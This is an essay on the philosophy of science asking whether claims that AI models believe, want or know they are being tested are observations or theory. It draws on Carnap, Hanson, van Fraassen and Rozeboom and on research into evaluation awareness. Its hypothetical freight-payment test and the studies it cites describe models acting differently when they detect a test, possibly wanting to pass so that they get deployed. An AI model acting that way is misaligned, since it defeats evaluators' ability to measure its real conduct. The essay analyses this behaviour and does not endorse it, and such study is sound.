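# Are claims about an AI system's goals, beliefs and situational awareness observations or theory?

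## What the question asks, and how philosophers separate observation from theory

Researchers often describe AI systems in psychological terms, writing that a system wants to avoid retraining, believes some claim, or knows that somebody is testing it. A statement that a system has a certain mental state is called an attribution. Philosophers of science distinguish statements that record what somebody observed from statements that posit something unobserved to explain those observations, but they disagree about where to draw the line. Attributions to AI systems fall in the disputed area. The classification affects how people can test a claim. They can check a recorded observation by looking again, but to test a posit they must first work out what observable consequences it would have.

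Most of these attributions concern language models. A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to each fragment of text that might come next. Software builds an answer by repeatedly picking a fragment, adding it to the text and running the function again. Many models write out some working before they answer, which researchers call the chain of thought. To get the probabilities, the function computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. The log of a test normally includes the text, often with the chain of thought, but not the activations.

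In a hypothetical test, a model handles payments for a fictional freight company. Its instructions require a manager's approval for any payment above £10,000. A payment of £12,000 is due within the hour, and the manager does not reply. A file in the same folder states that models that break company rules in this exercise will not be deployed. The chain of thought in the log reads: "The supplier names look made up and every amount is a round number, so this may be a test. The approval rule is clear. Hold the payment." The payment does not go out. The testers then run the scenario 50 times unchanged and 50 times with plausible supplier names, uneven amounts and no file about deployment. The payment stays on hold in 46 of the runs with the cues and 21 of the runs without them.

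Someone who has read the log and seen the counts might report any of the following:

1. The log contains the string "this may be a test".
2. The model wrote that it might be being tested.
3. The model acts differently when the testers remove the cues of testing.
4. The model believes that it is being tested.
5. The model is situationally aware: it knows what it is and what its present circumstances are, such as whether it is in training, testing or use.
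6. The model wants to pass so that it will be deployed.

A text search can settle the first report but not the last. Somewhere down the list the reporter stops recording and starts explaining, and there are reasonable arguments for placing that change at different points. It could come right after the first report, because saying that the model wrote something about itself already treats a string of characters as a sentence with an author and a meaning, when the string might be a quotation from some file. It could come after the third, since the first three mention only text and conduct. Or it could come later still, if a belief can be as plain in what a system does as annoyance is in a colleague's reply.

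### Two vocabularies

The logical empiricists, a group of philosophers active in Vienna and Berlin between the wars, gave the most fully developed answer. They wanted to explain why good science deserves a trust that propaganda and quack medicine do not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009), they looked for the explanation in scientists' reports of what they observe and in the logic that connects those reports to theories. They therefore treated the distinction between observation and theory as a distinction between kinds of words. Carl Hempel's version, which Norton (2025) quotes in *The Terminal Obsession* as the classic statement, divides the non-logical terms of a science in two. A term is observational if direct observation can decide, in suitable circumstances, whether it applies. The remaining terms are theoretical.

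The observation language consists of the terms scientists in a field use to state what they accept without inference, plus any terms they can define from those. A theoretical term is one that they apply by inference and cannot define in the observation language.

In *Philosophical Foundations of Physics* (1966), Rudolf Carnap, the movement's most systematic writer, warned that philosophers and physicists use "observable" differently, so what belongs in the first class depends on who is speaking. Philosophers mean properties that the senses perceive directly, such as blue, hard and hot. Physicists also include any quantity that a simple procedure can measure, such as a temperature of 80 degrees. If an ammeter, which measures electric current, points to 5.3, the philosopher objects that somebody saw a pointer and inferred a current. The physicist agrees that this is an inference but considers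 it too simple and well established to worry about. Carnap thought neither was wrong, because directness comes in degrees and each author draws the line where it is convenient.

Even so, he thought the two sorts of term enter science by different routes. An iron bar expands when heated. Repeating this with other bars, then other metals, then other solids gives wider and wider laws, all of them about bodies, lengths and temperatures. No amount of widening produces a law about molecules. The word "molecule" has to come in with a hypothesis, which scientists then test through the observable laws that follow from it. The same holds for the freight test. Repeating it with a bank in place of the freight company, and then with other models, may give a broad law about cues and payments. That law won't include the word "belief" unless somebody adds it, and the obvious source is the way people already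 talk about one another.

A hypothesis about molecules implies nothing about thermometers by itself, because the word "thermometer" does not occur in it. To connect the two vocabularies, we need what Carnap called correspondence rules. One rule states that the temperature of a gas, as measured by a thermometer, is proportional to the mean kinetic energy of its molecules. With this rule, we can use a calculation about molecules to predict a thermometer reading.

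Frederick Suppe, a later critic of the whole approach, set out its final form with some care. The theory, as Suppe, in *What's Wrong with the Received View on the Structure of Scientific Theories?*, reconstructs it, has a language whose non-logical terms fall into two classes with no member in common. The observation terms get their meaning directly, by standing for observable things and properties. The basic observation language contains only these terms, and it also leaves out quantifiers such as "all" and modal words such as "possibly", which belong to a logically extended version. Theoretical terms get whatever empirical meaning they have from two sets of postulates:

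- The theoretical postulates, T, contain theoretical terms only.
- The correspondence rules, C, are mixed. There are finitely many of them, they are consistent with T, and each makes essential use of at least one term from either class.

The theory is the conjunction of the two, TC, and it interprets its theoretical terms only in part. Suppe explains "in part" with a result from logic. A predicate P is explicitly definable from the observation terms exactly when any two interpretations that make the theory true, cover the same things, and agree about every observation term also agree about which things are P. Correspondence rules usually exclude some ways of applying P but leave several possible, so they don't explicitly define it.

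The freight test can show what that amounts to. Pair each run that has the cues with a run that lacks them, and let x range over the fifty pairs. Write Wx if the chain of thought in the run with the cues contains the word "test", Dx if the payment went differently in the two runs, and Bx if the model believed, in the run with the cues, that it was being tested. Now adopt two rules for every x:

- (Wx ∧ Dx) → Bx: both signs together suffice for belief.
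- Bx → (Wx ∨ Dx): belief requires at least one of the signs.

Under the two rules, pairs with both signs count as cases of belief, pairs with neither do not, and pairs with exactly one are undecided. If 20 pairs are undecided, then 2²⁰ ways of assigning belief to the pairs, a little over a million, are consistent with every log and both rules. A third rule, perhaps one about activations, would reduce that number but might not reduce it to one. According to Suppe, Hempel expected that one of the usual ways to tie a theoretical term to observation would be to give it a necessary condition and a different sufficient condition, as these two rules do.

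One way to remove the guesswork from a theoretical term is to define it by how it is measured. The physicist Percy Bridgman took roughly this approach. He held that each procedure for measuring a current defines its own concept, so there are strictly a dozen concepts of current, and physicists speak of one for convenience. Carnap allowed that a term could be given rules strong enough to define it, but said it would then stop being theoretical and join the observation language. He advised against this for terms like "electron", because physicists keep adding new ways of measuring things and a definition would exclude them. A laboratory would face the same problem if it defined evaluation awareness, the part of situational awareness that concerns being tested, as the appearance of the word "test" in the chain of thought. Anyone could then observe evaluation awareness with a text search, but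 a model whose chain of thought never used the word would be unaware by definition, whatever its activations or behavior showed.

In Carnap's view, a theory that yields no new empirical laws is logically equivalent to the laws already known. If "the model believes that it is being tested" led to no prediction beyond the counts of 46 and 21, it would only restate those counts.

### Words, things and statements

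So far "observable" has applied to words. People also apply it to things and to statements, and arguments go wrong when they shift from one use to another. Suppe points out that Carnap's division combines two divisions. One separates the properties and entities that people can observe directly from those they cannot, and the other separates observational terms from theoretical ones. Carnap needed the two to match. A concern with statements motivated both divisions. The testing of theories had to rest on something unproblematic, and the truth of a statement about what somebody can directly observe seemed relatively unproblematic.

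A claim can easily meet one of the three criteria and fail another. "There was a red stone here a million years ago" uses only observational words and describes a visible kind of thing, but nobody can check it by looking. "The electron microscope is switched on" contains a theoretical word, yet a visitor can check it from the doorway. In the freight case, "the log that the testers deleted contained the string" resembles the sentence about the stone, because it uses plain words but nobody can any longer observe whether it is true.

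The word "believes", a model's belief (a state, if there is one) and the statement "the model believes that it is being tested" each need a separate argument about whether they are observational or theoretical. Testers might agree at a glance on which transcripts display belief, and so accept the statement on sight, even if the belief itself is a hidden state inside the machine.

### The same word for seen and unseen things

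In 1962, Hilary Putnam argued that the division between observational and theoretical vocabulary does not match the division between observable and unobservable things. His example was Newton's theory that light consists of tiny corpuscles, which applies colour concepts, a standard example of observation concepts, to particles nobody can observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) offers a reply on Carnap's behalf. Carnap was designing an artificial language for analysing theories, and such a language can have two predicates, red₁ for things large enough to see and red₂ for the rest.

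Suppe takes the difficulty further than Putnam did by applying it to properties. If a property is observable only when people can always detect it directly, then blue isn't observable, because some blue things are too small to see. Neither is "warmer than", because nobody can compare an object at −250°C with one at −273°C by touch. If detecting it directly sometimes is enough, then electric charge is observable, since anyone can detect it by putting a finger in a socket, and Carnap certainly wanted charge to count as unobservable. Classifying particular occurrences of a property avoids both problems, so that the redness of a barn is observable and the redness of a microscopic speck of blood is not. But this has the odd result that if someone smashes the smallest visible red object, the pieces are no longer red in the observable sense. Suppe nevertheless thinks the objection falls short, because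 it shows only that ordinary scientific usage contains no natural line between the observable and the unobservable. Carnap had little reverence for ordinary usage and could draw the line by decision.

That seems right, but it creates a problem when the word is "believes". People learn the word from cases where they know a lot about the believer, such as what she has seen, what she says and what she does next. Someone who follows Carnap's recipe could introduce believes₁ for people and believes₂ for language models, which would avoid the objection that a familiar word had changed its meaning. But believes₂ would at first have only the meaning its correspondence rules gave it, and applying anything known about human believers to models would require a separate argument. Saying that a model *wrote* something raises a milder form of the same choice between extending a familiar word and introducing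 a new one. We can watch a clerk write with a pen, and what happens in a data centre yields a similar product through a less similar process.

### Observation that depends on theory

A more sweeping objection is that there are no neutral observations to report in the first vocabulary. In *Patterns of Discovery*, Hanson (1965) imagines Johannes Kepler and Tycho Brahe on a hill at dawn and asks whether they see the same thing. Kepler holds that the earth moves round a fixed sun, Tycho that the sun moves round a fixed earth. Their retinas receive the same light, but Hanson answers that a retinal reaction is a physical state, whereas seeing is an experience. He also rejects the view that the two men have the same visual data and interpret them differently. He points to line drawings of a transparent cube, which a viewer sees now from above and now from below. The lines stay the same, but the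 viewer just sees a cube from one side or the other, without being aware of first taking in a pattern and then interpreting it. Likewise, to see something as an X-ray tube is to see that it would smash if dropped on stone. Hanson concludes that knowledge is part of seeing from the start, which makes seeing a "theory-laden" undertaking.

In one of his examples, a reader of English sees words on a page directly, without first seeing marks and interpreting them, while an infant sees only marks. If reading works that way, a tester reading a transcript may report "the model wrote that it might be being tested" as immediately as "the log contains the string". The second, more elementary report might even take more effort, as proofreaders find when they try to attend to letters.

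The historian of science Thomas Kuhn took the idea further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on theory and observation, he drew on an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people trick playing cards, such as a black four of hearts. People reported seeing normal cards and could describe the trick ones correctly only after repeated exposures. Kuhn concluded that scientists with conflicting frameworks have different experiences when they look at the same thing, and lack a neutral language in which to settle their differences. Applied to AI, this would mean that a researcher convinced that models have beliefs sees an admission in the log where a sceptic sees a likely continuation of the prompt, and that they have no neutral way to settle the disagreement.

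Norton replies first that Hanson confuses two senses of "see". Two people looking at a house can receive the same visual stimulation even though only one of them recognises a childhood home, and this is not mysterious once the two senses are kept separate. Norton's second reply grants that no description is free of all theory but denies that anyone needs one that is. To decide between two particular theories, scientists need only trace the chain that produced the result back to a stage they can describe without using either theory. Norton calls this winding back. For example, in 1926 Dayton Miller reported detecting the earth's motion through the ether, the medium that older physics supposed light to travel in. Einstein's theory did not allow such an effect. Both sides could still agree on which result was in dispute, because they could describe it as a shift of light and dark bands in an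 instrument over the course of a day.

In another such case, Joseph Priestley thought burning released a substance called phlogiston and Antoine Lavoisier thought it took up oxygen, but they gave similar figures for how long candles burned and mice survived under closed jars. One objection to separating observation from theory is that there is no sharp line between perception and thinking, and therefore none between observation and theory. Fodor (1984), in *Observation Reconsidered*, disputes the psychology behind this objection and proposes a different account of how perception and thinking are related.

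With transcripts, it is unusually easy to return to a description both sides accept. The believer and the sceptic dispute the fourth report, but both will accept the first, which is worded neutrally. Anyone can also reread the log, whereas Kepler and Tycho had no such record. But part of the objection survives, because what people know affects what they record. Kuhn observed that a follower of Aristotle watching a pendulum would have measured the weight of the stone and the time it took to come to rest, and would have ignored the angle and the time per swing, which mattered to Galileo. Similarly, testers who expect a model to mention tests will search the logs for "test" and miss a chain of thought that reads "the set-up looks contrived". Their count would be accurate, but it would be a poor guide to how often the model remarks on its circumstances.

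### Observable things under theoretical names

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen accepted that theory runs all through scientific language but kept the notion of the observable. He applied "theoretical" to words and "observable" to things, and whether people can see a thing does not depend on what they call it. For example, an infant who has never heard of X-rays can see an X-ray tube. The phrase "something too small to see" contains no technical words, yet it describes a thing nobody can observe.

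Van Fraassen's rough guide, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, is that a thing is observable if there are circumstances in which we would observe it, with our unaided senses, if it were present to us. The moons of Jupiter count as observable because a traveller who went there would see them. A person using a microscope sees an image and relies on theory for the claim that the image shows a cell, so cells do not count. "Us" means the community whose science is in question, and what that community's senses can do is itself a scientific question. The boundary is vague, but van Fraassen thought this harmless as long as there are clear cases on both sides. He gives the example of light, saying that someone who has always taken it to be real can come to appreciate that it is not observable, and that they could have remained agnostic about it without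 denying any of the phenomena.

Paul Churchland objected that van Fraassen's boundary between the observable and the unobservable gives too much importance to a biological accident. Distant things count as observable because people can change their location, but very small things do not because people cannot change their size. The reply on van Fraassen's behalf is that the boundary affects only how much a person need believe and does not mark a deep division in nature. On his view, science aims at theories that are right about everything observable. A scientist can accept such a theory, reason within it and use it to plan experiments while suspending judgement about what it says of unobservable things.

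By van Fraassen's criterion, the activations in the freight test are clearly unobservable. They are electrical states of a chip, far too small to see, and a researcher sees only a table or a plot. The text on a screen is observable, though the file behind it is not. If a belief is a physical state of the hardware, it is unobservable too. If it is a pattern in what the model does, the conduct that makes up the pattern is observable, though nobody can see all of it in a single look. We therefore cannot use the criterion to decide whether a model's beliefs are observable until we specify what a belief is. Van Fraassen's view still allows a tester to use "the model believes that it is being tested" to design the next experiment while being committed only to the claim's predictions about text and conduct coming out right.

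### Four criteria and the six reports

Few philosophers now expect to find a pure observation language. In *Scientific Realism and Observation Statements*, Wright (1993) argues that scientific realism, the view that theories can be true of a world beyond what people observe, still needs something of the old notion of an observation statement. Without it, realism is hardly better off than the positions it was supposed to replace. On this argument, many critics of the logical empiricists were too quick to welcome the notion's collapse as a victory for realism. Four criteria survive from the old notion, and the logical empiricists hoped these would always go together.

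One criterion for an observation statement is that the reporter does not infer it from other statements. The psychologist William Rozeboom built an account of evidence on beliefs of this sort, which he called datum beliefs. Whether a statement meets the criterion depends on the reporter's training. In one of Hanson's examples, a surgeon sees that a wound is septic, where someone else would have to work it out.

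Hempel came to hold that observation reports should describe public facts that different people can check, such as a pointer meeting a mark or a Geiger counter clicking. But observers can agree and still be wrong. In the 1920s, Hans Pettersson's assistants watched a screen for faint flashes and reported that silicon and certain other elements gave off particles under bombardment. Researchers in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory saw no such particles. The physicist James Chadwick visited Pettersson's laboratory and, without telling the assistants, alternated the normal arrangement with one in which no particle could reach the screen. The assistants reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

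Suppe thinks science has only ever required data to be independent of the theory being tested. The data may depend heavily on other theory, as long as nobody is currently questioning it. The philosopher Joseph Sneed made this idea exact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on theoretical terms, he counts a term as theoretical relative to a theory if every method of finding out what it applies to relies on some axiom of that theory. Force is theoretical relative to classical mechanics because every way of determining a force uses one of the theory's laws, but distance is not, because it can be measured without them.

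**Definability.** Somebody can define every term in the statement from terms that already meet the other criteria.

| Report | No inference | Agreement | Independence | Definability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The log contains the string | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2. The model wrote that it might be being tested | disputed | mostly | disputed | disputed |
| 3. It acts differently without the cues | no | yes | yes | yes |
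| 4. It believes that it is being tested | disputed | disputed | disputed | disputed |
| 5. It is situationally aware | no | disputed | disputed | disputed |
| 6. It wants to pass so that it will be deployed | no | no | no | disputed |

The independence column concerns theories of the model's mind. The first report still relies on theories of how computers store and display text, and a strict philosopher would add that a screen is an instrument, but nobody in the dispute about models' beliefs doubts those theories.

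The verb in the second report is ambiguous. It could mean only that the model's output included an English sentence to the effect that the present situation may be a test, which any reader of English can confirm. It could also mean that the model asserted something about itself. Asserting is something speakers do on purpose, so this stronger reading raises every difficulty that the fourth report does.

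The claim about the cues is a well-supported inference. The gap between 46 and 21 runs out of fifty is about six times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But stating the claim takes only the words "payment" and "hold" and a list of what the testers changed. It is what Carnap called an empirical law, and a clear example of a claim that people infer without positing anything unobservable.

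Every column is in dispute for belief, as definability illustrates. David Lewis, who also wrote on theoretical terms, proposed counting a term as observational relative to a new theory if people already understood it when the theory arrived. By that standard "believes" is observational for any theory of language models, since English speakers have used the word for centuries. By Carnap's standard it is theoretical unless someone can define it in terms of text and conduct. Those who take it as theoretical can still keep its content without the word. They replace it with a variable and claim that something plays its role, which gives what is called a Ramsey sentence. Those who take beliefs to be patterns of behaviour think that a definition, or something close enough to one, is available.

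A claim of situational awareness also implies that the model has a general capacity and that it is right about its situation. One log is only one piece of evidence for the capacity. The testers know that the freight company does not exist, but a reader with only the log could not tell whether the model had recognised a test or mistaken a real company for a fake.

The claim that the model wished to be deployed goes furthest beyond the record. The chain of thought mentions the approval rule but not deployment. A reader infers the wish by combining the file in the folder with an assumption about what the model cares about, and a model that was only following clear instructions could have left the same log. The drop from 46 to 21 is evidence against plain rule-following, but the testers changed the names, the amounts and the file all at once, so the counts don't show which change caused the drop.

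## Rozeboom's account of datum beliefs, applied to language models

William Rozeboom's account of scientific evidence starts from beliefs that are not inferred from other beliefs. By the time he wrote, few philosophers still thought that science rests on pure sense experience, and many held that every observation report contains some theory. Rozeboom (1970), in *The Crisis in Philosophical Semantics*, accepted much of this. But he thought that scientists still draw a line between observation and theory, and that we can find it by looking at how they argue instead of asking what the senses can detect. His account applies to any group of people who argue from some of their beliefs to others, including people who test language models, though he did not discuss AI.

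Rozeboom described empirical research as having two parts. Scientists acquire some beliefs without inferring them from anything, and hold them with strong conviction, although any of them could be wrong. They then use these "datum" beliefs, as he called them, as evidence to decide how confident to be in other claims. A chemist who sees litmus paper turn red and concludes that the solution is acidic has a datum belief about the paper and an inferred belief about the solution. If a colleague points out that the lamp over the bench is red, the chemist will give up the belief about the paper, but it was a datum belief until then.

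A science's observation language takes its basic words from datum beliefs. Theoretical terms are the words in the science's conclusions that can't be defined using those basic words. The distinction is therefore between vocabularies, so a sentence can be observational even if someone had to infer it. For example, "This paper will turn red tomorrow" is a prediction, but it is observational because all its words could occur in a datum belief.

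Rozeboom put the distinction more exactly for two sets of words in one language. The words in one set are theoretical with respect to the words in the other if two conditions hold:

1. Nobody can define any of them from the observational words. More strictly, no expression built wholly from observational words is equivalent to any of them in meaning.
2. Every sentence that contains one of them gets all its credibility from sentences that contain only observational words, through its logical relations to those sentences.

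He labelled this "Heuristic Simplification 1" and meant it as a first approximation. "Bachelor", for example, fails the first condition with respect to a vocabulary that includes "unmarried" and "man", because it only abbreviates them. "Red" meets the first condition with respect to words for shapes, since no description of a shape means "red", but it fails the second, because people see that a thing is red rather than working it out from its shape.

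Rozeboom also pointed out that what people accept as a basis for inference varies from one person to another, and even from one moment to the next in the same person, so a word is theoretical only relative to somebody at some time. Because the two conditions compare one vocabulary with another, a language can have many layers. The words in each layer are theoretical relative to the layers below and observational relative to those above. For example, an electrician's word "current" might be theoretical relative to pointer readings, while a physicist treats currents as data in an argument about electrons.

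### The six reports as layers

The plainest vocabulary for the freight test has words for strings, payments, the items the testers changed, and counts. A tester who opens the log and sees the string has a datum belief in that vocabulary. The belief is open to correction, because she might have opened the wrong file.

The third report, that the model acts differently without the cues, can be stated without any additional terms. It therefore belongs to the observation language on Rozeboom's account, although testers infer it and it is not a datum belief.

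The second report adds the words "wrote that". In the weak sense, they describe only the text's content. Nobody could define this by listing strings, because there are endless ways to express the thought and any string on the list might turn up as a quotation. But most readers of English don't infer a text's content from a belief about its exact wording. People often remember the content of a message after forgetting its wording, and then they have no belief about the string to infer it from. For these readers, "wrote that" is related to strings as "red" is to shapes. For somebody with little English who works through the log with a dictionary, the same words may well be theoretical.

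The fifth report, about situational awareness, may not need a new layer once "believes" is available, although it sounds the most technical of the six. If being situationally aware means, roughly, having reliably true beliefs about what one is and what circumstances one is in, then anyone who understands "believes" can define it. "Reliably" is vague, but Rozeboom did not think that vagueness makes a word theoretical. His example was "tall", which is too imprecise for anyone to deduce with complete confidence that John is tall from the datum that he is 74 inches in height. It would be odd to call the word theoretical for that reason. The fifth report is still a stronger claim than the fourth and needs more evidence.

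The sixth report introduces the word "wants", which does not fit neatly into a layer above "believes". Testers can infer a wish to be deployed from the held payment only if they assume the model believes it will be deployed if it passes. Inferring a belief about being tested from the same payment requires an assumption about what the model wants, since a model with no interest in passing would have no reason to treat a test differently. Each claim gets some of its credibility from the other, so it is natural to put both words in a single layer above the vocabulary of strings and conduct.

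### Whether "believes" meets the two conditions

In the string vocabulary, the obvious way to define "believes that it is being tested" is by a list of strings that the model produces, but different sensible lists give different results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, for two of Anthropic's language models. When asked after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Claude Opus 4.5 detected evaluations 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, 45.5%. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated unprompted only 2.3% of the time, against 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Between the two models, the belief became more than three times as common if we define it by the answers, but fell to about a fifth of its former rate if we define it by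 unprompted mentions. A competent speaker of English can accept both sets of figures and still ask which model more often believed that it was being tested, so neither definition captures what "believes" means.

A more elaborate proposal uses many outputs at once. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, represent a model's degree of belief in some claim by a hidden number z between 0 and 1. They asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields. In one field the cases were patients who might have chronic kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability, while others asked for a decision or a bet. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

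log-odds of answering yes to question j = αⱼ + βⱼ × (log-odds of z).

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The number αⱼ shifts the point at which the model switches from no to yes on question j, and βⱼ controls how sharply it switches. Both can differ between questions, but z must be the same for every question about a given patient. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time.

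No single answer defines z in this scheme. Even when a model states a probability outright, Smolin and Wilder treat the statement as a noisy measurement of z. The case for any particular value of z rests on the recorded answers and the assumptions that connect them to z. This makes z about as close as AI research comes to a theoretical term of Rozeboom's kind. A critic who holds that attributions describe patterns of behaviour could reply that z is only a convenient summary of the answers, in which case the first condition fails.

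The ordinary word "believes" is harder to fit to the second condition, because the condition covers every sentence in which the word occurs, including "I believe that the manager has gone home". A person who says this does not normally infer it from observations of her own speech and conduct. So "believes", taken as one word of English, is not theoretical relative to strings. To apply Rozeboom's test, we have to treat the word as evaluators use it of models as a separate term, which amounts to introducing the "believes₂" that Carnap's recipe suggested. Evaluators' practice with this narrower term does fit the second condition. Donnelly and colleagues reviewed how researchers measure evaluation awareness and found that the label always comes from something observable. Some researchers ask the model, some search its chain of thought, and others go by the origin or phrasing of the prompt.

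Adding "wrote that", in the weak sense, to the observational vocabulary still does not let us define belief. Suppose we say that a model believes it is being tested when it writes that it is. This definition fails because models write many things while playing a part. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that language models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to role-play, and that a change of context easily changes what they appear to believe. A model playing a suspicious clerk, for example, will write suspicious things whether or not it believes them. Requiring the model to write sincerely would make the definition circular, because writing sincerely means writing what one believes. The first condition therefore still holds.

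This would be less secure if "wrote that" had the strong sense, in which the model asserts something about itself. Asserting something arguably means presenting it as what one believes, so the observational vocabulary would already include belief. An evaluator who starts with the strong sense can easily infer "the model believes it", because she has already assumed, without argument, most of what the inference needs. In the weak sense, she still has to infer the belief, though the inference is shorter than one from strings.

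### What knowledge of training adds

Testers rarely begin with the log alone. They know that developers trained the model on a vast amount of human writing, including discussions of how people test AI systems. This knowledge could greatly affect what they conclude. Suppose two testers agree that a log is four times as likely if the model believes it is being tested as if it does not. Before reading the log, one tester put the chance that the model had this belief at 50% and the other at 5%. After reading it, the first should put the chance at 80% and the second at about 17%. Most of the remaining disagreement comes from their earlier estimates, so it may look as if the attribution does not get all its credibility from observational sentences.

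Whether this breaks Rozeboom's second condition depends on where the earlier opinions came from. The condition still holds if one tester is more confident because she knows facts such as "The training text contained many descriptions of AI tests". That sentence is about strings, and the condition does not require the evidence to come from the log under discussion. The condition is harder to satisfy if she reasons that people who write like this usually believe what they write, and that training on human writing should produce something similar. Her first premise applies "believes" to people, and she accepts it partly because she knows her own beliefs without inference. If the word means the same when applied to the machine, the credibility of the attribution does not all come from strings and conduct, and the condition fails. If it means something different, she needs a further argument that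 the machine's state resembles the human one. The condition also fails if she starts with an opinion that has no basis.

Donnelly and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe somebody is evaluating them. Further training discouraged the model from discussing evaluation in its chain of thought. Knowledge of this training is unusually important for interpreting the model's answers, because a reader who lacked it could not take a § as a sign that the model believes somebody is evaluating it.

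But the training did not guarantee that the sign would go with the belief, so Donnelly and colleagues had to check. When they told the model only that it belonged to the fictional family, it produced the sign in 5.0% of its answers to HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for safety testing. When they added that the conversation was an evaluation, the rate rose to 94.3%. In a set of agent scenarios called Agentic Misalignment, the same addition raised the rate only from 0.2% to 0.4%. Knowledge of the training gave them reason to expect a link between the sign and the belief, but that expectation held much better in some settings than in others. Both the training and the counts can be described in terms of documents, prompts and symbols, so using prior knowledge in this way still meets the second condition.

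### The user and the evaluator

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to help her appeal a parking fine. It drafts a letter, asks for the date on the ticket and suggests a photograph of the road sign. She tells a friend, "It really wants to help." She hasn't weighed any evidence for this. A plausible explanation, according to *LLMorphism* (2026), is that for most of history nearly all open-ended, meaningful language came from human speakers, so people have learned to treat anything that produces it as having a mind.

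If she holds this belief with conviction and reasons from it, for example by concluding that the chatbot would have warned her if the deadline had passed, then it is a datum belief of hers and "wants" is an observational word for her. Rozeboom's account allows this because it makes the line between observation and theory relative to a person. She could still be wrong, since datum beliefs can be false. Whether effortless attributions are reliable is a separate question.

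However, her words may not express a belief at all. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, distinguishes ten attitudes that someone could have when saying that a chatbot is conscious, and suggests that much of the discussion also applies to other humanlike descriptions of AI. The list starts with strategic pretence. Peters gives the example of the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, which advertises it as something that "cares" while stating on a help page that it is not sentient. Other people say what they think an interviewer expects, or pretend for fun, as they might with a cartoon character. Someone can also accept a claim as a working premise without judging it true. Actual beliefs come later in the list, first half-hearted ones and then full ones.

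Rozeboom's definition rules out most of the earlier attitudes. Pretence involves no conviction. A working premise serves as a basis for inference, but the person chose it and may not be convinced of it. The parking-fine user has a datum belief only if she would rely on it when something was at stake, perhaps by not checking the deadline. Social behaviour towards a chatbot is not enough, since a person can thank it out of habit without believing anything about its wishes. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier research by Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon, who distinguished mindlessly applying social rules to computers from deliberately believing that the machine has human characteristics.

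An evaluator who reads the same conversation has to argue for the same sentence, so "wants" is theoretical for her. Developers train chatbots to give helpful replies, so she would expect the letter and the questions whether or not the chatbot wants anything. To argue that it does, she would look for behavior that this training explains less easily, such as help that continues in unfamiliar situations or when the instructions discourage it. She would also have to consider whether the chatbot is playing the part of a keen assistant.

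Each woman has her own line between observation and theory, so the two do not contradict each other about where it lies. The user's belief might become a hypothesis as she learned more about AI, since Yan and colleagues cite research in which people who knew more about it were less inclined to describe a language model in human terms. The evaluator's hypothesis might become a datum belief. After she has read several thousand transcripts, "it thinks this is a test" may strike her as immediately as a septic wound strikes Hanson's surgeon, and she might have difficulty explaining to a newcomer how she knew.

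### Whose datum beliefs belong to the science

Rozeboom wrote sometimes of a science's datum beliefs and sometimes of a person's, and he did not explain how to get from one to the other. He seems to have had trained researchers in mind, since he referred to language practices "at the highest levels of cognitive sophistication" and thought that everyday observational words are usually too unclear for technical reports. A workable rule in this spirit is that a statement counts as a datum for a field when people in the field accept one another's reports of it without asking for an argument. By this rule, the user's statement that the chatbot wants to help is not a datum for the study of language models, though people who study users could count the fact that she said it as one.

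Yan and colleagues work in roughly this way. Under their codebook, a message is labeled as attributing a mind to the assistant based on its wording, which leaves open whether the assistant has one. Two trained coders agreed closely on 30 test messages, scoring 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But the codebook's rules affect what the data mean. For example, "What do you think?" counts as an attribution, although people might ask it out of habit. About 34% of user messages contained an attribution by this measure. Language models played both the users and the assistants, so the figure doesn't measure how often people make such attributions.

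In research on evaluation awareness, rules of this kind often use mental vocabulary from the start. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) had one language model grade the output of others from 0 to 3, where 2 means "explicit awareness" and 3 means "strategic adaptation". They told the grader to choose the lower grade whenever it was uncertain. The grades served as data when they compared them with measurements of activations, but strategic adaptation is theoretical relative to strings, since it implies that a model changed its answer because of something it had recognised. *Value Leakage* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 7, and under its instructions, remarks about being in a simulated environment count as evaluation awareness. The freight log, with its remark that the supplier names look made up, might well receive a middling grade under the *Value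 Leakage* rules and a low one under those of Heidari and colleagues.

Crediting the grading model with the datum beliefs would also be a mistake, because it would assume that language models have beliefs, which is part of what researchers are trying to find out. The researcher's own datum belief is that the grader returned a 2. From this she infers that the text expresses awareness, and her inference depends on how well the grader applies the rules. She can support it by comparing the grader with people. Yan and colleagues did this and found that their automated grader matched the coders' agreed labels 95% of the time.

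### How theoretical words get their meaning

Rozeboom thought that theoretical words get their meaning much as theoretical sentences get their credibility. Some concepts might be innate, and people learn some words by having examples pointed out to them. Any other word begins as an arbitrary sign and must acquire its meaning from use alongside words that already have meaning. He concluded that the meanings of theoretical terms depend wholly on their use with observational terms. Earlier empiricists, himself included, had looked only at the sentences scientists accept. He now allowed that sentences scientists doubt or hope to be true might also contribute to a term's meaning.

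The two rules for the freight test tie belief to the word "test" in the chain of thought and to a change in the payment. They are a small example of joint use. Someone who didn't know the word "believed" could learn a little about how to use it from these rules.

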